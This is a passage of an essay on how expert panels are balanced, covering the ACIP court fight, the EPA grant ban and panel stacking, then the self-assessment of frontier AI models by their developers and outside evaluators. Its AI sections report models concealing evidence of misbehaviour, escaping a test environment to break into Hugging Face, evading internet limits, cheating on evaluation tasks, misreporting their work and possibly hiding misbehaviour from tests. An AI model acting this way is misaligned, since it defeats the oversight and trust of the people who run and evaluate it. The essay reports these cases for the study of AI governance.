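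On 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended 13 of the appointments. Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, accepted that many members were experts in their own fields, but found that few knew much about vaccines. The committee's charter called for people knowledgeable about immunisation, or with expertise in using, researching or assessing vaccines. On the most generous reading, only six of the 15 current members had meaningful experience of this kind. Murphy had assumed that two of those six, whom Kennedy appointed after the medical groups filed their motion, were qualified. Six other members appeared to have no such experience, and the remaining three had some but not enough, in his view, to count as experts. Levi, for example, had published two papers on vaccines, both within months of his appointment.

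Murphy also compared the way Kennedy had chosen members with the committee's usual process. ACIP had a membership balance plan, a document setting out the expertise it needed and how to look for it. Under it, officials wrote to professional organisations and universities, collected references and conflict-of-interest forms, and had a steering committee review the applicants. The process usually took about two years. Kennedy had been health secretary for less than four months when he made his first appointments, and the department had published no call for nominations. Murphy treated this as strong evidence that little thought had gone into balance.

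Murphy ruled mainly on expertise and process, reasoning that people who are not experts cannot represent the range of opinion among experts. The medical groups had argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's views, but Murphy did not rule on their argument about improper influence or settle which opinions about vaccines deserved a seat.

This is a sensible way to avoid listing the sides, but it doesn't ensure that more than one is represented. If Kennedy had spent two years finding thirteen vaccine researchers who all opposed the existing childhood schedule, they would have met the charter's test of expertise. A judge would then have had to decide whether the committee also needed people who supported the schedule, and how many.

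The finding on expertise was also provisional. The government had relied on short biographies from the committee's website, and Murphy acknowledged that fuller evidence might show some members to be better qualified. Levi told The Defender that he did not understand how a judge could assess members' qualifications. That worry is fair if a court is ranking scientists, but less so if it is checking whether the record shows any vaccine experience. Siri blames the Justice Department for not submitting members' full CVs.

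Murphy suspended all 13 challenged appointments because he thought the whole process was flawed. The government had asked him to suspend only as many members as needed to balance the committee. He declined because vetoing individual members would have meant choosing the committee himself. He also suspended the votes the committee had taken and a January 2026 decision, made without consulting ACIP, that cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from seventeen to eleven.

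### The appeal and the empty committee

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments. In *Defendants' Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), it objected to the judge's member-by-member review of qualifications. *Defendants' Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026) mentions two grounds on which the appeals court might rule for the government without considering balance. The medical groups might have no right to challenge the appointments, or an appointment might not be the kind of final decision that courts can review.

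At the hearing on 6 October 2026, some of the three judges questioned how Murphy had justified the suspension. According to Cyprus Mail, Chief Judge David Barron said that the order lacked any explanation of the legal authority for blocking the appointees, and that it was hard to know what harm the order was meant to prevent. Muyskens (2026), in *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*, also reports that one judge could not tell what authority the order was based on.

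Murphy had cited a law that lets courts postpone an agency's action while a case continues. He had also argued that further votes would take up doctors' unpaid time, for which they could never recover anything from the government, though he called the question of harm close. The doubts reported from the hearing are about the postponement. An appeals court could share them and still think the committee was unbalanced, so we might learn nothing about what balance requires from a ruling for the government.

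According to the blog post *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (thevaccinecourt, 2026), the public docket showed no decision as of 10 November. By then officials had cancelled ACIP's March, June and October meetings, and the next one was due in late February 2027. As an example of the consequences, the blog notes that the FDA approved a new mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026, but private insurers and Medicaid have no obligation to cover it without an ACIP recommendation.

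Each side can blame the other for the delay. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that any committee Kennedy appointed would end up "right back in court". But Murphy had refused to forbid ACIP from meeting and said it was the agency's job to strike a new balance. Siri, who supports changing the committee, points out that the health department could have appointed new members at any time.

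Jaxen reports in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* that the government published a call for nominations on 30 October. The Defender quotes the call as seeking a "balanced range of scientific, clinical, and public health expertise", along with people who understand consumers' views. The charter, which officials had rewritten earlier in the year, now calls for a balance of specialties that includes toxicology and biostatistics. A lawyer for Children's Health Defense said this "broadens the universe of qualified candidates considerably".

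There is a good case for adding a biostatistician to a vaccine committee, but the agency has also changed the charter that Murphy used to assess its appointments. A future committee with few vaccine specialists might satisfy the new charter, and a court would then have less basis for judging the appointments.

### Exclusion rules that lean one way

Kennedy gave financial ties as the reason for removing the old members, and his department then defended the new ones as balanced. Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had earlier used an exclusion rule alone. In October 2017 he barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees, saying that advisers should be independent of the agency. The EPA awards many of these grants to university scientists who study the effects of pollution. Pruitt placed no similar ban on scientists who took money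 from the companies that the EPA regulates.

The concern about grants had some basis, because a scientist who hopes for another grant may hesitate to criticise the agency that awards it. But a company's consultant also hopes for more work, and banning one group but not the other changes which way the panel leans. In the invented pool of 40, such a ban corresponds to the rule that lowers the estimate to 21%.

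The Boston court agreed to review balance in a lawsuit over this ban. In 2020 two other federal courts ruled against the ban, chiefly because the EPA had not properly explained why it abandoned its earlier position that a grant did not prevent a scientist from giving impartial advice. The agency dropped the ban that year. The judges could compare the new rule with the old one and look for a reason for the change, so they did not have to decide how many university scientists a balanced committee needs.

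The FDA usually leaves a similar record when it uses conflicted experts. If a committee member has a disqualifying interest and the agency still wants her to take part, it must grant her a waiver. It must also publish the waiver, with the nature of the interest and the reasons it needs her, which lets outsiders dispute those reasons.

In 2025 the agency also began holding expert panels outside its committee system, on subjects such as hormone treatment for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy. The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that give an agency collective advice, so it may not cover meetings where experts only give individual opinions. Most speakers on the antidepressant panel emphasised harm to the baby. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the panel "alarmingly unbalanced" because it said too little about the harm of leaving depression untreated.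 Obstetricians prescribe these drugs, so they have a professional position to defend. But the agency had not published a list of the positions it meant to include, so no one could check whether the panel included them.

### Complaints about who was on the panel

People who complain that a panel is unbalanced usually have a view themselves. The campaign group CSPI, which counted industry ties on the National Academies' panels in 2006, had long campaigned against food companies. That history affected what it chose to count, though it doesn't make the count wrong. CSPI judged balance by members' ties to industry. Someone more worried about researchers' attachment to their own theories would have sorted the same members differently and might have found other panels unbalanced.

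Under the Academies' rules, other members can offset the leanings of scientists with industry experience. This general answer to such complaints is reasonable in principle, but it leaves the Academies to judge whether their own panels are balanced. Readers who have only the members' names and short biographies cannot easily check that judgement.

A dispute about COVID-19 concerned views more than money. In 2022 Jeffrey Lazarus and colleagues published a consensus statement in *Nature* on how to end the pandemic as a public health threat. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's overall response and then answer again. A core group drafted the statements, and 386 experts from more than a hundred countries and territories voted on them, with very high levels of agreement.

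Kasper Kepp, John Ioannidis and many colleagues objected in *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* (2024). They reported that at least 35% of the core group had advocated eliminating the virus (Zero-COVID) and had been leading members of advocacy groups. With rare exceptions, the published statement did not mention this. Ioannidis had also taken a public position, arguing since March 2020 that governments were taking drastic measures on poor evidence, and several of his co-authors had criticised restrictions.

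Anyone can check the claim about undeclared advocacy against public records, whatever the critics think about lockdowns, and it is a good reason to want such affiliations declared. The claim that stacking the panel threatened the validity of the result is much harder to establish, because nobody ran a second panel without the advocates, and hundreds of people outside the core group voted for the statements. However, the organisers also chose those people, and voters could only accept or reject what the drafters wrote. As with the planners of NIH's conferences, the advocates could have influenced the outcome more by writing the questions than by voting on them.

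### Which rule leaves clearer traces

If an official can use either kind of rule to pick a conclusion, it matters how easily other people can detect this. An exclusion rule usually leaves the better record, because everyone can read the rule and see who lost their seats. Critics of the EPA's ban could see immediately that it affected university scientists and spared company consultants, and could ask whether the agency would accept the same rule in reverse. An official who bars people who take money from one side but not those who take similar sums from the other owes an explanation.

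Decisions about balance can leave almost no record. An official may consider fifty people, reject those she expects to disagree with her and announce twelve names with impressive biographies. Unless she also wrote down the positions she wanted to include and the people she considered, nobody else can tell what she did. The ACIP case looks like an exception because the committee already had a charter, a balance plan and a customary process, so Murphy could see, without knowing Kennedy's motives, that he had departed from them.

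The federal rules used to require agencies to prepare a membership balance plan whenever they set up or renewed an advisory committee. Murphy notes that the government removed this requirement in December 2025, although ACIP still had its own plan. If an agency sets up a new committee without a plan, critics have much less to compare its members against.

A regulator that wanted to be trusted could create the record voluntarily. Before inviting anyone to the additive panel, it could publish the positions it plans to include and its reasons for leaving any out. It could then publish a list of everyone with the required expertise and draw the members of each group by lot. The official would still control the list of positions and the definition of expertise, but could no longer pick the most persuasive consultant and the least persuasive campaigner. A random draw might produce a weak panel,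 so the regulator would probably want a large pool of strong candidates.

### Balance and false balance

False balance means giving a position much more weight than the evidence for it warrants, to appear fair. The term is best known from journalism. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view.

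On a panel that votes or averages, the same mistake changes the result directly. Suppose the regulator surveys 100 toxicologists who have studied the additive. Ninety-four put the risk at about 10% and six put it at about 50%, so the average is 12.4%. A panel with six members from each camp would report 30%. Its members would all be qualified, and a reader might mistake their estimate for the opinion of the field.

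Most specialists can share a mistake, so a majority does not settle who is right. But the minority can make its case without half the seats. One dissenter was enough to help the three-person groups choosing a pilot, although a lone dissenter on a panel of twelve may find it harder to be heard. Two members from the minority, with time to present their evidence, might be a fair compromise. If the others still kept to 10% after hearing it, the panel's average would be about 17%. If the minority persuaded them, the average would rise further because of the argument rather than the number of seats the minority held.

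The regulator still has to decide whether a minority deserves even two seats. How well people can explain their position is a more useful guide than how many hold it. A toxicologist who thinks the risk is 50% should be able to say which results she relies on, why the studies that found no harm missed it, and what finding would lower her estimate. Her opponents should be able to do the same. People who cannot answer such questions may still have a legitimate complaint about a policy, but they add little to an estimate of the risk. A biased official could still judge one side's answers more harshly, so the regulator should publish both sides' answers.

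Some disputes about balance also arise because a committee does two jobs. ACIP weighs evidence about how often a vaccine prevents disease or causes harm, then recommends who should have it. Parents who want more say over the hepatitis B dose at birth have a view on the recommendation, and a committee that ignored them could fairly be called unbalanced. But their view is not evidence about how many babies would catch the virus without the dose. A member chosen to represent consumers could therefore help decide what to recommend without voting on the size of the risk.

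## AI developers as judges of their own models' safety

A vaccine committee estimates a risk and then recommends what to do about it, but it does not make the vaccine. A frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, often does all three for its own product. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had tested the model, compared the results with a definition of "critical" danger that it had written itself, published its conclusions and decided who could use it. A regulator might want a company to do some of this work and not the rest, so it helps to separate five tasks:

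- supplying information, such as access to the model and records of what it has done;
- running tests;
- choosing what counts as dangerous, including how bad and how likely a harm must be before the company has to act;
- writing the conclusion that other people read;
- deciding whether to release the model.

The general argument for involving developers is that they have the model, the records and much of the skill needed to test it. The argument against is that a reassuring answer brings them revenue, raises their share value and helps them keep up with competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after its rival Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing for expected public share sales, and a company that pauses alone at such a time may lose customers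 and investors to one that carries on. These arguments do not apply equally to all five tasks.

### Supplying information

Developers have the best claim to judge their own models' safety, because nobody else can do it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and described incidents from inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Someone who tested only the product on sale would probably have missed these incidents. METR also thinks that checking whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

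The danger is that developers will disclose their safety records selectively. An evaluator who does not know whether a record exists can infer nothing from its absence, as with the manufacturer that may or may not have measured its additive. An official could reduce this problem by asking every developer for the same information, such as a list of all the safety tests it started, including those it abandoned.

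A developer can also hold records without knowing what is in them. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. A few weeks earlier, METR had counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its models as a reassuring sign.

OpenAI's monitoring may have improved since then. On 20 September, another model got around its internet restrictions during training. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two incidents differed, so comparing them is at best a rough guide to whether monitoring improved. The July delay is still a good reason to let outsiders read some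 of the logs too.

### Running the tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. An AI system has to work out the rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. The benchmark measures general ability, not danger, but it shows unusually clearly how much test conditions can change a result.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of just 7.8% on the ARC Prize foundation's benchmark puzzled OpenAI's researchers. They found that the foundation's set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The set-up also dropped the oldest part of the record when it exceeded 175,000 characters.

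*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised its model Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI did this by keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old material where ARC Prize's set-up had deleted it. As the model's developer, OpenAI recognised a problem that ARC Prize, the benchmark's owner, had not treated as one.

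On 3 September ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra under both arrangements. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
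| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. Changing the set-up changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort. The effort setting has a large effect under the standard set-up and almost none under the other.

Both columns are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The other set-up measures how well a model does with features its maker designed for it. Many people mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9% from the second set-up with Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did this. Under the standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

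OpenAI's interest probably affected which result it investigated. A low score on a famous benchmark is bad for business, so its researchers had good reason to look for a fault in the test. But a low score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, is reassuring, so the company has less reason to ask whether a bare set-up held the model back. If Astra's hacking skill depended on the set-up as much as its puzzle skill did, a tester who chose the standard set-up and low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model capable of 98%.

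Developers can also change results after publishing them. TNW reports that a journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that five figures had changed. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A score for Anthropic's competing model on a mathematics test fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Two other Anthropic scores went up, although TNW thinks the changes mostly favoured OpenAI. OpenAI said that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise. That may well be true, but such noise lets whoever writes the announcement choose the run they prefer.

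Developers should run tests, since they often know best how to get good performance out of a model, but others need to be able to repeat those tests under conditions of their own choosing. Outsiders can develop the same skill. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, cleared every level with a set-up built by the chip maker Nvidia.

### Three answers from an outside evaluator

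METR does not sell AI models, but it faced a similar choice when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Sol's was difficult to measure because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

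An invented example shows why the treatment of cheating matters. A model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails at three and cheats successfully on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its time horizon must be shorter than 20 hours. If the evaluator discards the four tasks, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. METR's results for Sol followed this pattern:

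| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

Each rule has some merit. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have done it honestly if cheating had been impossible. Someone worried about loss of control may also consider the ability to find a hidden answer more alarming than the skill METR meant to test.

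The estimates are also unstable because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and did not reach OpenAI's "critical" level for AI that improves itself. OpenAI had supplied some of that evidence, in the form of benchmark scores.

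Excluding the developer therefore removes one reason to prefer a particular answer, but someone must still choose a rule, and that choice can change the answer by a factor of more than twenty. METR's usual rule happened to give the most reassuring of the three figures. METR had settled on that rule before it tested Sol, and it published all three figures so readers can compare them. A developer could also choose its rule in advance and publish every figure when it tests its own models.

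### Choosing what counts as dangerous

Developers set these limits in safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

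The statements of how much risk a company would accept were among the weakest parts. xAI set a limit for misuse of its models at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. An attack that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's limit but not OpenAI's. None of the twelve companies stated a limit that combined severity with probability. OpenAI's definition, for example, covers both a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance of 2,000 deaths, which are very different risks.

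Developers have an early idea of what their next models will be able to do and know which limits are testable. Before companies wrote these frameworks, there were often no written limits. But Rudner's argument about accepting hypotheses implies that no test result can determine how much danger is worth accepting. The people who might be hurt have at least as good a claim to decide that as the company does. Stelling and colleagues gave almost every developer 0% for seeking outside guidance on how much danger to accept.

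Competition can also loosen the limits. OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards against their competitors'. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, which was replaced in February 2026, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had an equally dangerous model without them. It reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. This is correct for one company at a time, but if three companies each release a dangerous model because the other two have done so, the public bears a risk for which none of them considers itself responsible.

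Outside evaluators often use the developer's definitions of risk levels. When METR concluded that Sol fell short of the "critical" level, it used OpenAI's definition of "critical". A developer that leaves all the testing to others can still greatly affect the result by writing the definition, much as the planners of NIH's conferences did by choosing the questions. I would therefore have the limits set by a public body that has to defend them, with developers only advising.

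### Writing the conclusion

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in the product, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model", meaning roughly the one that best does what its users and makers intend.

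The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a less favourable result. Mint reports that in the institute's simulations Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a software supply chain. The tests were different, so both results may be correct. But someone who read only the announcement would think the problem had largely gone away.

A score of 0% is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent trials, its true rate could still be about 3% (the usual 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). The model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR had observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment, and warned that if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, they might simply have learned to avoid detection. On that view, a fall from 48%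 to 0% is evidence of improvement only if somebody can rule out concealment.

The developer should have a chance to correct errors in other people's conclusions, since it may know that a test failed for a mundane technical reason. But it is a problem if the developer can prevent publication. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report on Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

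It seems to be normal for AI developers to keep control over what outside evaluators report about their models. All twelve companies assessed scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A company could protect its trade secrets with a much narrower right, such as asking a neutral lawyer to remove specific technical details, and publish its own reply to the rest of the report.

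### Deciding on release

Deciding whether to release a model is part of what the 1983 committee called risk management, because it involves weighing the model's benefits against its dangers. Companies usually make such decisions about their own products, within limits set by law. This is practical because the developer can act quickly, knows the consequences of a delay and bears some of the blame if things go wrong.

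OpenAI has shown that a developer will sometimes decide against its immediate commercial interest. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved the release on 28 September after its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on telling users about its work.

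This is fairly strong evidence because OpenAI intended to put the model into its main products, and it announced the decision a day before its annual conference for software developers. A company that admits its new model is too deceptive to sell is more believable than one that says its model is safe, like the industry adviser who concedes that a risk is at least moderate. The case also shows that a developer's own tests can find serious problems before release.

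A single case is limited evidence. OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny after the summer's break-ins, so releasing a model that then misbehaved might have harmed it more than a delay. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare example of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and reports that the new model did worse than the old one in two safety evaluations, which it doesn't name. We would learn more from knowing how many models went on sale despite similar results, because one scrapped launch doesn't show whether developers stop every model they should or only one in ten.

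OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. It was the first model OpenAI planned to release that reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. The framework promised to halt development at that level, but only until the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI itself judges when they are. The company had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted the large run after meeting new requirements that it says it set itself. The requirements may have been demanding, but no outsider had the authority to say that OpenAI had not met them, so the public has to trust OpenAI, which would have lost most from a longer pause.

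A developer can always decide not to release its model, and that should not change. But if a model crosses a publicly agreed danger limit, it seems reasonable to require someone else's agreement as well as the developer's before it is released.

### A first draft from the developer, and a challenge from outside

Some of the 22 specialists at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argued that developers should have to produce at least the baseline risk model. A risk model lays out the steps by which an AI system could lead to harm and estimates the probability of each. Outside evaluators would then validate, challenge or extend the developer's model with independent information.

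Suppose a developer estimates that 200 criminal groups a year will try to use its model to attack hospitals. It thinks the model will get 5% of them past a technical obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them, and that half of those will then succeed. Its baseline is therefore

200 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5 extra attacks a year.

An outside evaluator gives the AI model to inexperienced hackers and finds that it gets 15% of them past the obstacle, which raises the estimate to 15 attacks. The two sides now know they disagree about one number, and a better experiment could help settle it. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such trials to check parts of a risk model, since nobody can check the whole model against catastrophes that have not happened.

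The proposal puts the expense on the company that profits from the model and gives critics something definite to attack, which they mostly lack now. Stelling and colleagues found only one reference to outside validation of risk models in the twelve frameworks. It was in Anthropic's framework and concerned the security of its models, not its main categories of risk. No developer scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet or contribute to its plans for testing what a model can do.

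These ratings have weaknesses. They measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. SaferAI, the organisation behind the ratings, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings also change with the criteria used: Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. But the finding about outside checks is easier to verify than the overall scores, because anyone can read the frameworks and look for the commitments.

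An evaluator who sees the developer's numbers first may shift her own estimates towards them even if she distrusts them, as Cain's students did despite a warning. The evaluator in the hospital example should therefore write down her own estimate for each step before she reads the developer's.

A baseline can also leave out whole scenarios, and a missing scenario is harder to notice than a low number. Jackson and colleagues point out that if a risk model covers only a fraction of the possible routes to harm, its total will tend to be too low. None of the twelve developers had committed to a process for finding kinds of risk outside its existing categories. Outsiders would need enough time and money to build the missing parts of the risk model, which is much more work than reviewing a document. They would also need to be independent of the developer, and the workshop's participants thought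 that no organisation should provide services to a developer and later audit it.

### Two public panels on AI

Governments have set up two scientific panels that keep developers out of writing the conclusion, at least formally, and their rules on interests differ.

The EU's scientific panel on AI advises the officials who enforce the AI Act and can alert them to risks from general-purpose models. Article 68 of the Act requires its members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Each member must also make a public declaration of interests. In 2025 the European Commission advertised 60 places, with renewable two-year terms. The Act does not specify whether a past consulting job or a research grant from a developer would end a member's independence, so much depends on how the Commission interprets the requirement.

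The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. Secretary-General António Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 applications, and the General Assembly appointed them before their first meeting in March 2026. According to the UN transcript of his announcement, Guterres said the members serve in a personal capacity and are "independent of any government, company, or institution".

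The EU's rule is about a member's connections, so an engineer at OpenAI could not sit on its panel. The UN's formula could be about her connections or only about her conduct, because someone can speak in a personal capacity while a company pays her salary. Whether she could sit on the UN's panel depends on what "independent" requires. A published declaration of each member's interests would make this easier to judge, but the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 contains none, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The preliminary report names the panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't state how much they gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture.

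In September, Byline Times reported that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had also financed AI companies it assessed. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) presents the UN's response as an acknowledgement of conflicts. A shared donor is a weaker link than a fee from the company itself, but it would matter more if the donor still owned part of the company. Itemised declarations would let readers check whether it did.

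Neither rule excludes people with views, so neither body is a panel of experts without them. The UN panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI for years. At the time of the preliminary report, he said that science could not guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Members with different opinions may balance him, but a rule about company ties cannot ensure that balance.

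Developers also influence these panels by supplying evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warned about companies assessing their own systems, but relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about what AI can do. The panel may have had little choice, since much of the evidence comes from these sources. But it could have stated who ran the test behind each result it used and under what conditions, as ARC Prize did when it published two scores for the same model.

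## Outside evaluators who depend on AI companies

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or examines the developer's safety practices. The developer usually decides which evaluator to invite, whether to pay it, what its staff can see and for how long, and how much they can publish. An evaluator whose report embarrasses the developer may not be invited back for a long time. Evaluators therefore have something to lose from an alarming conclusion, even if none of their staff have ever worked for the developer or owned its shares.

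### The first embedded assessments

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external connection, much as a customer would use them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded assessments, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Some industries already do this. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

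The first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer took place at Anthropic in March 2026. METR sent one person for three weeks to test part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought some would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

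This is good evidence that access matters, but it was an easy test of independence. A company usually wants to hear about holes in its monitoring, so METR and Anthropic had little to disagree about, and Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. METR's public report describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to act.

In the second, harder assessment, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI in July and August 2026 to find out how its agents had behaved during the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI set the study period as 7 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). For events outside that week, readers had to rely on OpenAI's own report, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how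 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as the full account.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Charnock and colleagues add that they could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

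METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They disclosed that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. When deciding what to include, they had considered that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They had taken no payment from OpenAI, according to a passage quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An evaluator that earns nothing from a company can therefore still have a reason to be gentle with it, because the evaluator wants such investigations to continue.

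### Who chooses the evaluator

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluators' present dependence on AI companies with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they wanted to sell. If one agency refused to give a security the top grade, the bank could take it to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, and investors who relied on those ratings lost money when the housing market collapsed.

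Shopping around can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous and any competent evaluator has a 20% chance of missing the danger. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 20% chance of getting a false pass. If it hires three, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only the most favourable report, its chance of having a false pass to publish is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

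With five evaluators it is 67%. None of them has done anything wrong, so investigating the one whose report was published would not reveal the problem.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement that would stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. A public list of every assessment a developer commissions would also help, much as a register of additive studies would.

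Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A separate body, the fund administrator, would ask qualified evaluators to submit plans for each assessment. It would judge their competence first and compare prices only among those whose plans were good enough. The developer could object to the chosen evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not pick a replacement.

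This would largely end shopping for evaluators, but it would give the administrator much the same power as an official who balances a panel. Kalkar and colleagues suggest published rules and a selection committee whose members serve fixed terms, declare conflicts of interest and withdraw when they have one. Outsiders could then at least check the committee's choices against its rules.

### Who pays

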